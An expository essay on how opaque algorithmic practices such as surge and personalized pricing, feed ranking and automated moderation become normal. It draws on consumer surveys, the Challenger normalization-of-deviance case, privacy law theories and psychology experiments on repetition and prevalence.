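# How Opaque Algorithmic Practices Become Normal, and What That Does to the Recognition of Harm

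## What normalization means and why silence is hard to interpret

Passengers in neighbouring seats on a flight have often paid different fares, because airlines change their prices with demand and the time left before departure. Many travellers accept this. *By Fair Means or Foul?*, a study of demand-based pricing by the British consumer organisation Which?, drew on four focus groups with 31 people in total. Participants tended to defend such pricing for flights, where an empty seat is a waste, and to condemn it for concert tickets. One compared tickets with shops, which do not double the price of the last three items on the shelf. A traveller who accepts that the person in the next seat paid less may well object to the same practice at a grocery till. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), by the American think tank Groundwork Collaborative, which campaigns against such pricing, opens with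 a scene in which one shopper pays $4.99 for a box of Cheerios and the man behind her, asked for $6.12, tells the cashier that he should pay $4.99 too.

The two reactions come from different people, and the scene at the till is only an illustration. Not all travellers approve of variable air fares, either. A YouGov survey in 17 markets found that about as many people called them unfair as fair. The contrast still needs explaining. The two cases may differ in some way that matters, or people may simply have had longer to get used to one of them.

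Normalization is the process by which people come to treat as ordinary a practice they once saw as questionable. It shifts the baseline, the state of affairs against which a person or a regulator judges whether something is harmful or unfair. In shopping, the baseline is a reference transaction, meaning the price and terms a customer takes as normal. Owens (2026), in *Your Data, Their Profit*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, recalls that buyers and sellers haggled for thousands of years and that fixed, displayed prices emerged only in the nineteenth century. Shoppers who expect to pay the same price as the person ahead of them are therefore relying on a baseline that earlier generations did not have.

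Habituation is the narrower process of reacting less strongly to something because of repeated exposure. A passenger may stop feeling annoyed by fluctuating fares but still call them unfair when asked, because the baseline hasn't changed. The reverse also happens. People who grew up with price tags consider them normal without ever having had to get used to them.

A practice is opaque when the people it affects cannot see that it exists, what rules it follows or what it did to them. Opacity matters most under complaint-driven oversight, where enforcement starts mainly when an affected person reports a problem, because people report only what they notice, object to and think is worth the trouble of reporting. The alternative is an own-initiative investigation, which an authority opens without waiting for a complaint.

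### Four practices, and what the affected person can see

Surge pricing automatically raises the price for every customer at a given place and time when demand is high. The usual example is a ride-hailing app that charges more when it starts to rain. Riders can see the fare and watch it change, but they can't see the formula or what the fare would have been at an ordinary hour.

Personalized pricing uses personal data to set a price for a particular customer. Critics call it surveillance pricing, a term that also appears in several laws. Customers see one price and have no way of knowing which facts about them were used to set it or what anyone else would pay.

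Feed ranking is the automated selection and ordering of the posts a user sees. Users can sometimes guess why a post appeared, as when something they looked up in one app turns up in another. They do not see which posts the software left out, or how their feed differs from a neighbour's.

In automated moderation, software removes, restricts or demotes posts and accounts. Someone locked out of an account will notice, but may find it hard to learn whether software or a person made the decision. Demotion can leave no sign except a smaller audience, which might have other causes.

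Customers have trouble telling these categories apart. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which dozens of people requested the same ride within seconds of one another and received different base fares. Uber and Lyft attribute such differences to market conditions, but a single rider cannot check that explanation. Airline customers have the same problem. KQED reports that JetBlue's social media account advised a customer unhappy about a fare to clear the browser's cookies or use a private window. The company later called the advice mistaken and denied using personal information to set prices.

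Groundwork Collaborative and its partners addressed this problem at Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform, by having volunteers fill identical baskets at the same moment. Of 437 people who sent in prices, 193 supplied usable records. Nearly three quarters of the items had more than one price, and for those items the gap between lowest and highest averaged 13%. Age, income, race and gender did not explain who paid more, which fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random. On that evidence, Instacart was experimenting with prices rather than personalizing them. Instacart told retailers in its marketing that shoppers did not know they were in an experiment. The company had offered the tests since 2023 and, according to Fortune (2025), ended them in December 2025, after the investigation. Any silence from shoppers during that time is not evidence that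 they approved, because each of them could see only one basket.

### Four explanations of silence

Ignorance of this kind is one reason a practice may run for years without much protest. People may also object but feel resigned, understand the practice and accept it, or have come to judge it by a different standard. The last two are easy to confuse. Someone who learns why airlines discount seats and decides that no one is being exploited has applied an old standard to new information. When the standard itself has shifted, the same facts that would once have seemed unfair no longer do.

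The natural way to test whether people are silent out of ignorance is to describe the practice to them and see whether they start to object. Lake Research Partners' *Key Findings from Focus Groups on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports on three American groups held in April 2026. Participants were familiar with changing prices from airlines, hotels and ride-hailing, but virtually none knew of pricing based on personal data. After a brief explanation they called it "discriminatory" and "price gouging", and almost all wanted it banned or, failing that, a clear notice and a way to opt out. American Economic Liberties Project's *New Poll* (2026) reports a Colorado survey from the same month, in which nearly three quarters of voters had heard little or nothing about the practice and 78% supported a ban. That organisation campaigns for such bans and was involved in both studies, and the focus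 groups were used to test campaign messages. The strength of the reaction is therefore partly due to the wording, though the lack of prior knowledge is harder to attribute to it.

The grocery example mostly puzzled the focus groups, who thought of personalized pricing as something that happens online. Some participants also confused it with inflation. Metcalf, Moss and Singh (2023) argue in *The Social Life of Algorithmic Harms* that people can defend themselves only against harms they can put into words. A shopper who notices a high bill but doesn't know that stores can set prices for individual customers, for example, will complain about the cost of living, if at all.

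Resigned people already know about the practice, so disclosure tells them nothing new. Researchers have to ask them separately whether the practice is right and whether they could do anything about it. Researchers can also test behaviour by offering a remedy that works and counting who uses it. *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (2026), a study of technology in US prisons, shows how resignation can form. One participant sent complaints after the prison cut off communication with their family, then learned that no appeal was possible. Others described being defeated by a process in which nobody was ever accountable. Prisoners are an extreme case because they cannot switch to another provider. But the study also found that some participants expected so little that they felt grateful for the technology that was harming them. This complicates the whole scheme, because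 resignation may be one of the ways in which a standard shifts.

If people's acceptance of a practice is informed, they should be able to give reasons for it, and it should weaken when those reasons turn out to be wrong. A frequent ride-hailing user in the Which? groups, who had seen a £25 fare drop to £13 after a 20-minute wait, thought busy-hour prices were reasonable given traffic and fuel. Participants were more willing to accept surges that might bring out extra drivers than ticket prices that seemed only to raise profits. They knew about ticket pricing from the news, so knowing about a practice was not enough to make them accept it. But people are also good at finding reasons for what they are used to. A stricter test would be to tell some riders, in a city where it is true, that surges bring out no extra drivers, and see whether they still call the fares fair.

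Detecting a shift in the standard requires asking the same question years apart. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026) asked owners of internet-connected devices in July 2023 and again in April 2026 how concerned they were about the data those devices collect and share. Over that period, video doorbells spread from 33% to 41% of homes, and the share of device owners who were somewhat or very concerned went from 54% to 57%. The difference is too small to mean much, and newer owners may differ from earlier ones, but if growing familiarity were reducing concern, one would expect the share to fall. The survey's question on surge pricing has no earlier wave for comparison, so it cannot show whether answers have changed.

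Following the same people over time gives better evidence still. In *From Neglect to Resignation*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and asked them the same questions again in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Of the 25 who stayed to the end, 20 first accepted data collection, then grew wary and took some steps to protect themselves, and finally came to feel that nothing would help. In 2014, one of them thought it was reasonable for a phone to access photos and audio. By 2017 this person was wondering how things they had just seen got into their recommended feed, and by 2020 they were switching off permissions. In 2023 they said, "now I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all."

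Between 2014 and 2023, participants' judgment hardened, but their behaviour returned to inaction. Someone who counted only protective actions in those two years might have concluded that nothing had changed, or that people had grown comfortable. Not everyone followed this pattern: three participants kept up their precautions, one showed little interest throughout, and one had given up before the study began. The sample is small and was recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts. In China, a few apps combine payment, transport and identity checks, which makes them unusually hard to leave, so the proportions may well differ elsewhere.

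People asked how they felt ten years ago may answer by their current standards, an error that would spoil most attempts to measure how those standards have shifted. The study also guards against this problem. When a participant's recollection differed from the old transcript, Meng and colleagues took the transcript as the evidence of what that person had thought at the time.

### Justified acceptance and lost recognition of harm

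Even if the evidence shows that a standard has shifted, it doesn't follow that anyone has made a mistake. The move from haggling to price tags completely changed the baseline, but few people would say it kept shoppers from recognizing a harm. Some of the newer practices may turn out well too. Zhang (2025), a marketing professor at Wharton, argues that demand-based pricing can benefit both firms and consumers if firms handle it properly, and a participant in the Which? groups spoke warmly of an app that cuts the price of food as its expiry date approaches.

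We can say that people have stopped recognising a harm only if our definition of harm doesn't depend on their noticing it. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, take their definition from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A harm sets back someone's interests, leaving them worse off than they would have been without the act in question. A wrong is unjust treatment, and either can occur without the other. On this view, a harm can continue after everyone has stopped noticing it, because people's situation is compared with what it would have been without the practice, not with what they have become used to. Diberardino and colleagues mention adaptive preferences, which are wants that people have adjusted to fit their circumstances, as one reason why someone may not feel a setback that others would find obvious.

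Showing that people have stopped recognizing a harm therefore requires evidence that their judgment has softened and separate evidence that the harm is still there. The separate evidence can be hard to get. Groundwork Collaborative estimated that Instacart's tests could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, by applying the average 7% variation in basket totals to a year's groceries. That figure is the size of a swing between prices, not a measured loss. If Instacart reassigned customers at random from one test to the next, a household would sometimes have received the lower prices, and much of the difference would have cancelled out. A shopper who hears about the experiment and isn't concerned may be right about her grocery bill, but she may still have been wronged because the company experimented on her without telling her.

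Protest is no more reliable than silence as a guide to harm. When tickets for the Oasis reunion tour went on sale in 2024, British fans were furious because they believed prices were moving with demand. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator, later found that no algorithm had been adjusting those prices in real time, though fans may have had other grounds for complaint.

### Public judgment and official standards

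Regulators and companies also have baselines, which can shift while the public's stays the same. The best-known account is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, which introduced the term normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a drift within an organisation, in which a practice that breaks safety norms becomes normal because it repeatedly doesn't lead to disaster. Engineers had documented erosion of the shuttle's rubber seals, but each safe return made the next flight easier to approve, and public opinion played no part. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees carried out much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and managers at the regulator overruled engineers who raised concerns.

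Barkett and colleagues add that a new technology has no mature standard to depart from, so industry practice becomes the baseline. They think this describes AI development now, where the laboratories define, run and enforce their own safety evaluations. They base their argument on three well-documented failures, and acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

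Official standards can also tighten while a practice spreads. American state legislators introduced more than 40 bills on personalized and demand-based pricing in 2026, and Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey passed laws, according to Geoghegan and colleagues. Evidence about the public comes from surveys, interviews and behaviour, while evidence about officials comes from statutes, guidance and decisions in individual cases. A change in one set of records is not evidence of a change in the other. Public and official standards are still connected in practice when oversight depends on complaints, because an agency may keep its legal test unchanged but never apply it to a practice that people have stopped reporting.

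## Theories of how a routine practice changes the standard it is judged by

Several theories from sociology, fisheries biology, economics, philosophy and law describe how a practice can come to set the standard by which people judge it. They disagree about whether the standard that changes belongs to an organisation, a new generation, a customer or a court. Most also rest on a step that was assumed or borrowed from other research, not measured in the original work.

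### Departures that end well

Drawing on the documents, Vaughan (1996) argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that NASA's managers made a disastrous mistake by following the organisation's own routine for dealing with signs of danger. Vaughan rejects the account given by the press and the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of *Challenger*. Both blamed wrongdoing, saying that managers short of time and money had overridden the last-minute objections of engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets.

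The mistake built up over a series of flights. A rubber seal eroded, which its designers had not intended. Engineers looked for the cause and tried fixes such as adding a heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle came back. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the repeated fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Each flight with some erosion then served as a precedent for the next. By the time engineers warned about the cold before the last launch, the burden of proof had in effect moved to the people who wanted to stop, and the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers that flying was unsafe.

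The theory needs evidence for the step in which people take a safe return as proof that the fix worked. Managers might instead have stayed worried and given in to pressure, which would look the same from outside. Vaughan could tell the two apart only because NASA left such a full record. She told Times Higher Education that the extent of the data gave a first opportunity to study how an organisation's culture affects its decisions. Researchers rarely get comparable records from companies that set prices or rank posts by algorithm.

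An agency that waits for complaints is in much the same position as NASA's managers, but it has less evidence, because a shopper who overpays may never find out, while the loss of a shuttle is obvious.

### Newcomers and reference prices

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baselines", a form of drift in which people lose sight of earlier standards altogether, whereas NASA's managers could have looked up what the seal's designers originally required. Each generation of biologists treats the fish stocks it first sees as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with fewer fish and does the same, so stocks could collapse over a century without any generation recording more than a modest decline.

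In this account, the standard changes because people with the old one retire and people with a new one replace them. Nobody has to change their mind or get used to anything, but newcomers must either not know the older records or not use them. If the account is right, surveys should show older and younger people disagreeing while each person's view stays the same over the years. A generation can be short with software. For example, anyone who joined a social network after it began ranking posts has no earlier feed on that network to compare with the ranked one.

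Turnover has a similar effect on how people judge wages. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports a telephone survey of Toronto and Vancouver residents. One scenario described a photocopying shop that pays its only employee $9 an hour. Unemployment then rises until similar shops can hire reliable workers for $7. When the owner cut the employee's pay to $7, 83% of respondents called it unfair. When the employee left and the owner paid a replacement $7, 73% of a different sample found it acceptable, treating the replacement as having no claim to the old wage.

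Kahneman and colleagues explain such answers by the reference transaction. Customers and workers are entitled to its terms, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit. A firm may therefore pass on higher costs, but it may not exploit higher demand to increase its profit. When a grocer had paid 30 cents more for each head of lettuce, 79% of respondents found it acceptable to raise the price by 30 cents. When a hardware store raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, 82% thought it unfair. By this rule, surge pricing should be unpopular wherever it appears, because it automatically raises prices when demand rises.

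Under the same theory, surge pricing can become acceptable. Kahneman and colleagues write that the reference transaction matters "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and terms that people first see as unfair may in time become the reference. When a firm keeps unpopular terms in place, customers may stop thinking of alternatives and judge the next change against those terms. Competitors can help, since people object less to a price increase when other firms have already raised their prices.

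A firm's choice of words can also make a price more acceptable. When a popular car was scarce, 71% of survey respondents thought it unfair for a dealer who had been selling at list price to charge $200 more, but 58% accepted a dealer withdrawing a $200 discount. A ride-hailing company would probably meet fewer objections to the same prices if it called its peak fare the standard one and every other fare a discount.

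Kahneman and colleagues did not test whether unfair terms become the reference, but relied on psychological studies of adaptation. They claimed that people come to accept such terms only in the limited sense that alternatives no longer come readily to mind. They asked some respondents what fairness required and others what they thought the firm would do, and the answers were similar. This result is equally consistent with people adjusting their notion of fairness to what firms do and with firms keeping to what people already think is fair.

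Later experimental work supports part of the missing step. Herz and Taubinsky (2018), in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, found that buyers used to high market prices were more likely to see high prices as fair than buyers used to low ones. But this finding concerns the level of a price, and surge pricing is a method of setting one. A customer could come to regard $20 as a fair price for a shovel and still resent a shop that changes the price with the weather. With personalized pricing, customers do not see the method and can form a reference only from what they themselves have paid. Someone whom a shop had always charged more than others would see the higher price as normal without having accepted how the shop set it.

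### From common to acceptable

People can compare prices, but they often have no similar measure for surveillance, so how common a practice is may do more to shape their judgment of it. Rhee and Selinger (2021), in *Normalizing Surveillance*, argue that widespread surveillance will typically make people view it favourably. The more cameras people encounter, the more normal cameras seem to them, and people tend to feel better about things that seem normal than about things that seem strange. Those feelings then influence which policies they support.

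*Privacy Nicks*, a 2023 law review article by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan that builds on this essay, distinguishes two outcomes. People may stop thinking about surveillance because it has become too ordinary to notice, or they may come to see it as acceptable, even desirable. Only the second outcome changes the baseline, and showing that it has happened takes more evidence, because people can regard something as common without thinking any better of it.

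A change in how people feel about a practice may matter even when their moral judgment of it stays the same. Hartzog and colleagues imagine two people who both consider it ethically problematic to use Facebook. The one who also thinks it is normal feels less bad about staying and has less reason to leave. If the same holds for complaints, an agency could receive fewer of them about a practice that the public still thinks is wrong.

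Rationalization may also change the standard. People who depend on a platform they distrust, and see few alternatives, may ease their discomfort by telling themselves that privacy is overrated or already lost. This would turn resignation into something like approval, as may have happened to the prisoners who felt grateful for technology that harmed them. The Chinese phone users whom Meng and colleagues followed also had few alternatives, but most of them gave up without coming to approve.

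Hartzog and colleagues write that questions remain about whether favourable normalization exists, how widespread it is and whether it carries over from one setting to another. They say the ideal studies would follow people over time. Rhee and Selinger's largest claim is also conditional, that the effect can contribute to a slide in privacy and civil liberties if it is pervasive. Most of the support for the effect comes from experiments on repetition and frequency in other fields.

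The argument also works better for visible practices than for hidden ones. Neighbours can get used to a doorbell camera because they can see it. When a platform quietly demotes a user's posts, the user sees only a small audience and so can't become familiar with the demotion itself.

### Small intrusions and the legal threshold

*Privacy Nicks* adds law to this psychological account. A nick is a use of technology that lets more information about people be known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm. A chop carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. To tell them apart, Hartzog and colleagues ask how much easier the technology makes it to watch people, how sharply it breaks with existing norms, how much power it gives the watchers and how many people it affects. They call these rough guides and do not try to measure them. They add that the same technology can be a nick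 for one person and a chop for another, and that the heavier effects usually fall on marginalised groups.

Clearview AI is their main example of a chop. The company collected more than three billion images of faces from the internet and let police forces use them to identify strangers. When the *New York Times* exposed it in January 2020, Facebook and Twitter demanded that it stop, and Canada's privacy commissioner later called its activities illegal.

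Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras are harder to classify. Hartzog and colleagues discuss them as an example of how nicks work, even though the cameras made footage of residential streets cheap, gave the police a new source of it and sold in the millions, which all suggest a chop. They do so because the cameras spread slowly among people who already knew security cameras from banks and shops. They suggest that a few decades earlier, people would have reacted with disbelief or alarm to the idea of a whole street of neighbours filming one another.

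This makes the distinction awkward to test. If a chop is defined partly by the shock it causes, a technology can turn from a chop into a nick merely because people have grown used to it. To test whether nicks wear down resistance, a researcher would have to classify each technology by its cost, power and reach, and measure people's reactions separately.

Hartzog and colleagues think American privacy law overlooks nicks for three reasons, one of which is that it concentrates on harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required people who sue in federal court to show a concrete harm closely related to one that American courts have traditionally recognised. A slightly unsettling advertisement will not meet this requirement, even if many companies send similar ones.

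Another theory is waiver. Courts often hold that people who expose something to the public have given up their privacy in it, as the Supreme Court did in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) for a driver's movements on public roads. Companies get a similar benefit when customers click "I agree" under terms that almost nobody reads.

Hartzog and colleagues call the remaining blind spot proximity, a focus on what one action does to one person at one time. Someone who consents to facial recognition may not be harmed by it, but the company can use the data to improve a system that it then uses on other people. A judge who examines each camera separately will also miss the combined effect of having cameras on every building.

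While these intrusions go unregulated, people get used to them, and this changes the law through the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test, which Justice Harlan set out in *Katz v. United States* (1967). The test asks whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society is prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. If people have come to expect less privacy, a court that consults their expectations will protect less, and the next intrusion will be judged by a lower standard. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that judges take their standard from public expectations. Researchers can test it by examining both court decisions and the expectations themselves.

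To address this, Hartzog and colleagues want lawmakers to recognise harm to groups and society as well as to individuals. They also want rules for product design, such as privacy settings that default to the most protective level, which California has required for children. They would ban the most dangerous practices outright, because warrant and consent procedures are mostly lists of steps for the watcher to complete. They have little faith in attempts to "future-proof" the law with general principles, since any rule that applies only above a certain severity permits the nicks below it. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even seemingly benign uses of facial recognition can start the process of normalisation, so only a ban will work.

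A ban has the advantage of not depending on people's current expectations once it is in force. But lawmakers first have to pass it, and if the theory is right, support for a ban will be strongest early on, when they have the least evidence of what the technology does.

### When one step leads to the next

In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog and colleagues make a slippery slope argument and defend it as one. They quote the philosopher Anneli Jefferson's summary of the worry, that people will accept a series of restrictions they would have refused if all had been imposed at once. Critics usually reply that people notice where things are heading and stop in time. Anyone who makes a slippery slope argument therefore has to identify something that makes the next step more likely and explain why nothing will counteract it.

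The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes the clearest mechanism among these theories. In his example, a town installs street cameras under strict rules, with the support of residents who would oppose facial recognition. Over the years, facial recognition software becomes cheap. The town has already paid for the cameras, so adding the software costs little and is harder to argue against, even if nobody has changed their mind about privacy. A practice can therefore expand step by step because of cost alone, and its expansion is not evidence that people's standards have changed.

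Courts can reinforce this process. Hartzog and colleagues cite the legal scholars Matthew Tokson and Ari Waldman, who argue that judges tend to compare a new form of surveillance with the last one they approved. The difference usually looks minor, even if the new form differs greatly from the original practice. The precedent serves as the baseline for comparison, as the previous flight did at NASA.

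Small steps can also fail. Google introduced smart glasses with a camera, and a public backlash over privacy contributed to their failure. Meta announced in November 2021 that it would shut down facial recognition on Facebook. Hartzog and colleagues point out that smart glasses have since returned and been received more warmly, which they interpret as a shift in norms. Norms may have shifted, but the products and the companies selling them had also changed. If a backlash counts only as a delay and every later success counts as confirmation, no outcome could be evidence against the theory.

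Hartzog and colleagues' use of Ring's sales has a similar weakness. Amazon sold nearly 400,000 of the devices in December 2019 and more than 1.4 million in 2020, and they infer that the public can't have been very alarmed. But the buyers were the people doing the watching, so the sales don't show whether the passers-by and delivery drivers being filmed were alarmed.

The examples suggest that resistance is most likely when a change is sudden and easy to see, and when people can hold a particular company responsible. It is weaker where earlier spending has made the next step inexpensive, or where the person who decides gets the benefit and someone else bears the burden. A company can take many steps unopposed if nobody sees them, but people don't get used to those steps either, so their baseline stays where it was. When the practice comes to light, they confront all the steps at once. Instacart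 ran price tests for about two years before an investigation exposed them, and then ended them.

### Courts that restore an earlier balance

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) describes the opposite process. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. According to Kerr, when a new technology gives the police significantly more power, the Supreme Court tightens the rules to restore the earlier balance, and when technology makes evidence harder to get, the Court loosens them. Kerr compares the judges to drivers who press the accelerator uphill and ease off downhill to keep a constant speed.

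Wiretapping is one of Kerr's main examples. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Court declined to apply the Fourth Amendment to tapped telephone calls. By the time it decided *Katz*, the telephone had become far more important to communication, and the Court reversed itself. Familiarity did not lower protection in this case, but people had become used to relying on the telephone for private conversation, not to the police listening in.

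The correction took 39 years. Kerr blames the delay on the Court's having ruled before anyone knew what the telephone would become, and he advises judges to wait until a technology and its uses have settled. Waiting also gives legislatures, which can revise their rules more easily, room to act. Hartzog and colleagues argue that the damage occurs during this wait. People adapt while judges hold back, so the intrusion is already part of settled practice by the time the Court examines it. They conclude that equilibrium adjustment is impossible under current surveillance law.

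*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) gives some support to both sides. The Court required police to get a warrant before pointing a heat-sensing device at a home, which is the kind of tightening Kerr describes. But it stated the rule as applying "at least where" the technology was not "in general public use". Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the spread of such equipment would increase the threat to privacy while removing the protection. Kerr reports that within ten years thermometers using the same technology were selling for about $50, and it was no longer entirely clear whether police needed a warrant.

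The disagreement is largely about which baseline judges use. What people have become used to matters a great deal if judges ask what people now expect, but not if they ask how much the police could find out before the technology arrived. Kerr defends the comparison with earlier police powers partly because judges know so little about the effects of a new rule. Someone who was comfortable in a light jacket before the temperature fell can choose a warmer one without calculating heat loss, and judges can likewise start from a rule they know worked.

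The baseline in Kerr's theory is still not fixed. Slobogin (2011), in *An Original Take on Originalism*, treated the theory as a version of originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning, and objected that the theory does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions. Kerr replied in *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment* that his theory is about maintaining the status quo and is not originalism. But the status quo can shift without being corrected, because Kerr's courts respond when power changes significantly, and a nick is by definition too small to prompt a response. After enough nicks, a court could restore the balance of the previous decade and still leave people with much less privacy than they had two decades before that. Courts might therefore correct the chops and miss the nicks, in which case both theories would be partly right.

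Kerr has since grown more confident. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes Kerr as saying that equilibrium adjustment "is now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology". Kerr bases this on *Riley v. California* (2014), which concerned mobile phones, and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which extended protection to records of where a phone has been. These decisions are evidence against the claim that adjustment is impossible, but we can't tell from two prominent cases how many smaller intrusions never reached the Court.

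The Fourth Amendment does not bind a supermarket or a social network, so when a company gains power over its customers, a court cannot use the amendment to restore the earlier balance. That task falls to regulators and legislatures. Legislators answer to voters, who may have got used to the practice by then.

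## Laboratory experiments on repetition, gradual change and frequency

If repeated exposure to a practice makes voters less critical of it, legislators have less reason to restrict it. Researchers can seldom tell from surveys whether this happens, because people who often encounter a practice tend to differ in other ways from people who rarely do. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which wrongs participants read about repeatedly and which they see for the first time.

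### Repeated reports of the same wrong

People judge a wrong a little more leniently when they have read about it before. Psychologists call this the moral repetition effect. In a series of experiments that Daniel Effron of London Business School published in 2022, participants read descriptions of several wrongdoings, with only minutes between readings, and then rated how unethical each act was. When the descriptions were headlines about corporate misconduct, repetition lowered the ratings by 3 points on a 100-point scale.

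In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) studied repetition outside the laboratory, where people read about a scandal among other distractions and may not see it mentioned again for days. For 15 days, American online workers received five texts a day with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. Eight of the headlines were false, and each participant saw them between two and 16 times, counting the final survey. In that survey, 607 people rated the eight familiar wrongs and eight new ones. Headlines rotated between groups, so that a wrong familiar to some participants was new to others.

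Familiar wrongs received an average unethicality rating of 79.40, and new ones 80.85. Dividing the average difference between a person's two ratings by the standard deviation of that difference across people gives a standardized effect (dz) of 0.12, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 55 people in 100 would have rated the familiar wrongs more leniently than the new ones, and 45 more harshly.

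More repetition made judgments more lenient still, but each additional viewing had a smaller effect. Ratings fell by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of viewings, or about 0.55 points for every doubling and 2.2 points between one viewing and 16. If the same curve continued far beyond the range tested, a thousand viewings would lower a rating by about 5.5 points. That is far too little to make a wrong rated 80 look acceptable, though it might change the verdict in a borderline case.

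Participants also felt less angry about the familiar wrongs and found them less unusual. Reduced anger statistically accounted for about four times as much of the softening as reduced unusualness did, which points more towards habituation than towards the theory that people approve of surveillance because it seems normal. Pillai and colleagues caution that this kind of analysis cannot establish cause.

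The design could also miss a shift in the baseline. Participants received 75 texts about corporate misconduct in a little over two weeks. If reading them lowered participants' standards for companies in general, their ratings of the familiar and the new wrongs would have fallen together, and comparing the two would not reveal the change. Detecting it would require a separate group that received no texts, or texts about something harmless.

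Repetition also raised participants' belief in the false headlines, from 47.33 to 51.12 on a 100-point scale. This effect might help oversight, because news coverage of a real practice could likewise make people surer that it exists, though it could also slightly soften their judgment of it. For an agency that waits for complaints, the gain in belief may matter more than the softer judgment. These findings all come from short texts. In the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical*, Pillai expresses interest in testing videos and images as well.

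People hear about most scandals from several sources. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, reasoned that this repetition could push judgment in both directions, because each new report dulls the reader's feelings but also suggests that the wrong is notorious. They ran five experiments with 3,939 participants, and repetition reduced condemnation in three.

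The online supplement to *Affective and Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* details two of these experiments. In one, 1,003 people from the UK rated 14 corporate wrongs, half of which they had already read about in headlines from other news outlets. Familiar wrongs averaged 68.65 and new ones 70.52, a gap of 1.87 points (dz = −0.11, where the minus sign means more leniency towards familiar wrongs). By the same bell-curve calculation, about 54 people in 100 would be more lenient towards the familiar wrongs. In the other, 807 participants saw identical headlines that different social media users appeared to have shared, and the gap was 3.09 points (dz = −0.15). The effect did not shrink when participants imagined their ratings appearing publicly on social media, although Brady and Effron had expected it to.

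In a further experiment, the researchers told participants that each familiar wrong had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Participants' feelings about these wrongs still weakened, but their condemnation no longer did. Visible public anger may therefore keep people condemning a practice even after they tire of hearing about it, but a practice that nobody has discovered draws no public anger.

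### Rare wrongs and common ones

A wrong can also become more or less common, which is different from hearing one story many times. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, investigated what happens to a concept when its instances become rare. In the study closest to everyday moral judgment, 84 Harvard students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

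The share of clearly unethical proposals stayed at a third for half of the students and fell in stages from a third to about 4% for the other half. As unethical proposals became rare, the second group's concept of the unethical widened, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier accepted.

Normalization would require the reverse effect, in which people approve ambiguous cases because clear wrongs have become common. Levari and colleagues tested that direction only with coloured dots. Twenty-two students judged whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. When the share of dots from the blue half rose from 6% to 50%, students in that condition stopped calling some of the in-between dots blue, so the concept narrowed. Moral judgment may work the same way, but the ethics study only made wrongs rarer, and a small study of colour judgments is weak evidence for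 how the public judges companies. The sizes of these shifts are also hard to compare with the repetition effect, because Levari and colleagues report them as terms in a regression model rather than points on a rating scale.

Students still widened their concept of blue after the experimenters warned them that blue dots would become less common, and even when the experimenters told them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent participants. Officials who review a long stream of similar cases might shift their standards in the same way, even if they are told to keep them constant.

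Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, doubt that the effect is universal. They cite studies that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. They also discuss the explanation that people judge each case by how it ranks among others they have seen recently. In support, they cite later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rarer category covered a wider range, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. If people judge business practices this way, a shopper who has just seen several aggressive pricing schemes would find a milder one unremarkable.

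Frequency may also affect judgment more directly. In 2018, Lindström and colleagues described a "common is moral" heuristic, in which people infer that a behaviour is more moral because it is more prevalent. *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences* describes a related test, in which participants read stories about imaginary cities. In some stories one person did something often, and in others many people each did it rarely. Participants themselves judged an act slightly more acceptable when many people did it (0.64 against 0.61, on a scale where good acts averaged 0.96 and bad ones 0.13). This difference appeared mainly for acts that were neither good nor bad. When participants estimated how acceptable the city's inhabitants would find the act, the difference was about three times as large (0.72 against 0.62).

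People thus changed their view of what others accept much more than they changed their own standard. That fits the distinction Hartzog and colleagues draw between seeing a practice as ordinary and approving of it. The result suggests that the number of companies using a practice matters, as well as how often customers encounter it. A pricing method that dozens of retailers adopt might gain more acceptance than one that a single platform applies a billion times, especially if customers had no firm opinion of it at first.

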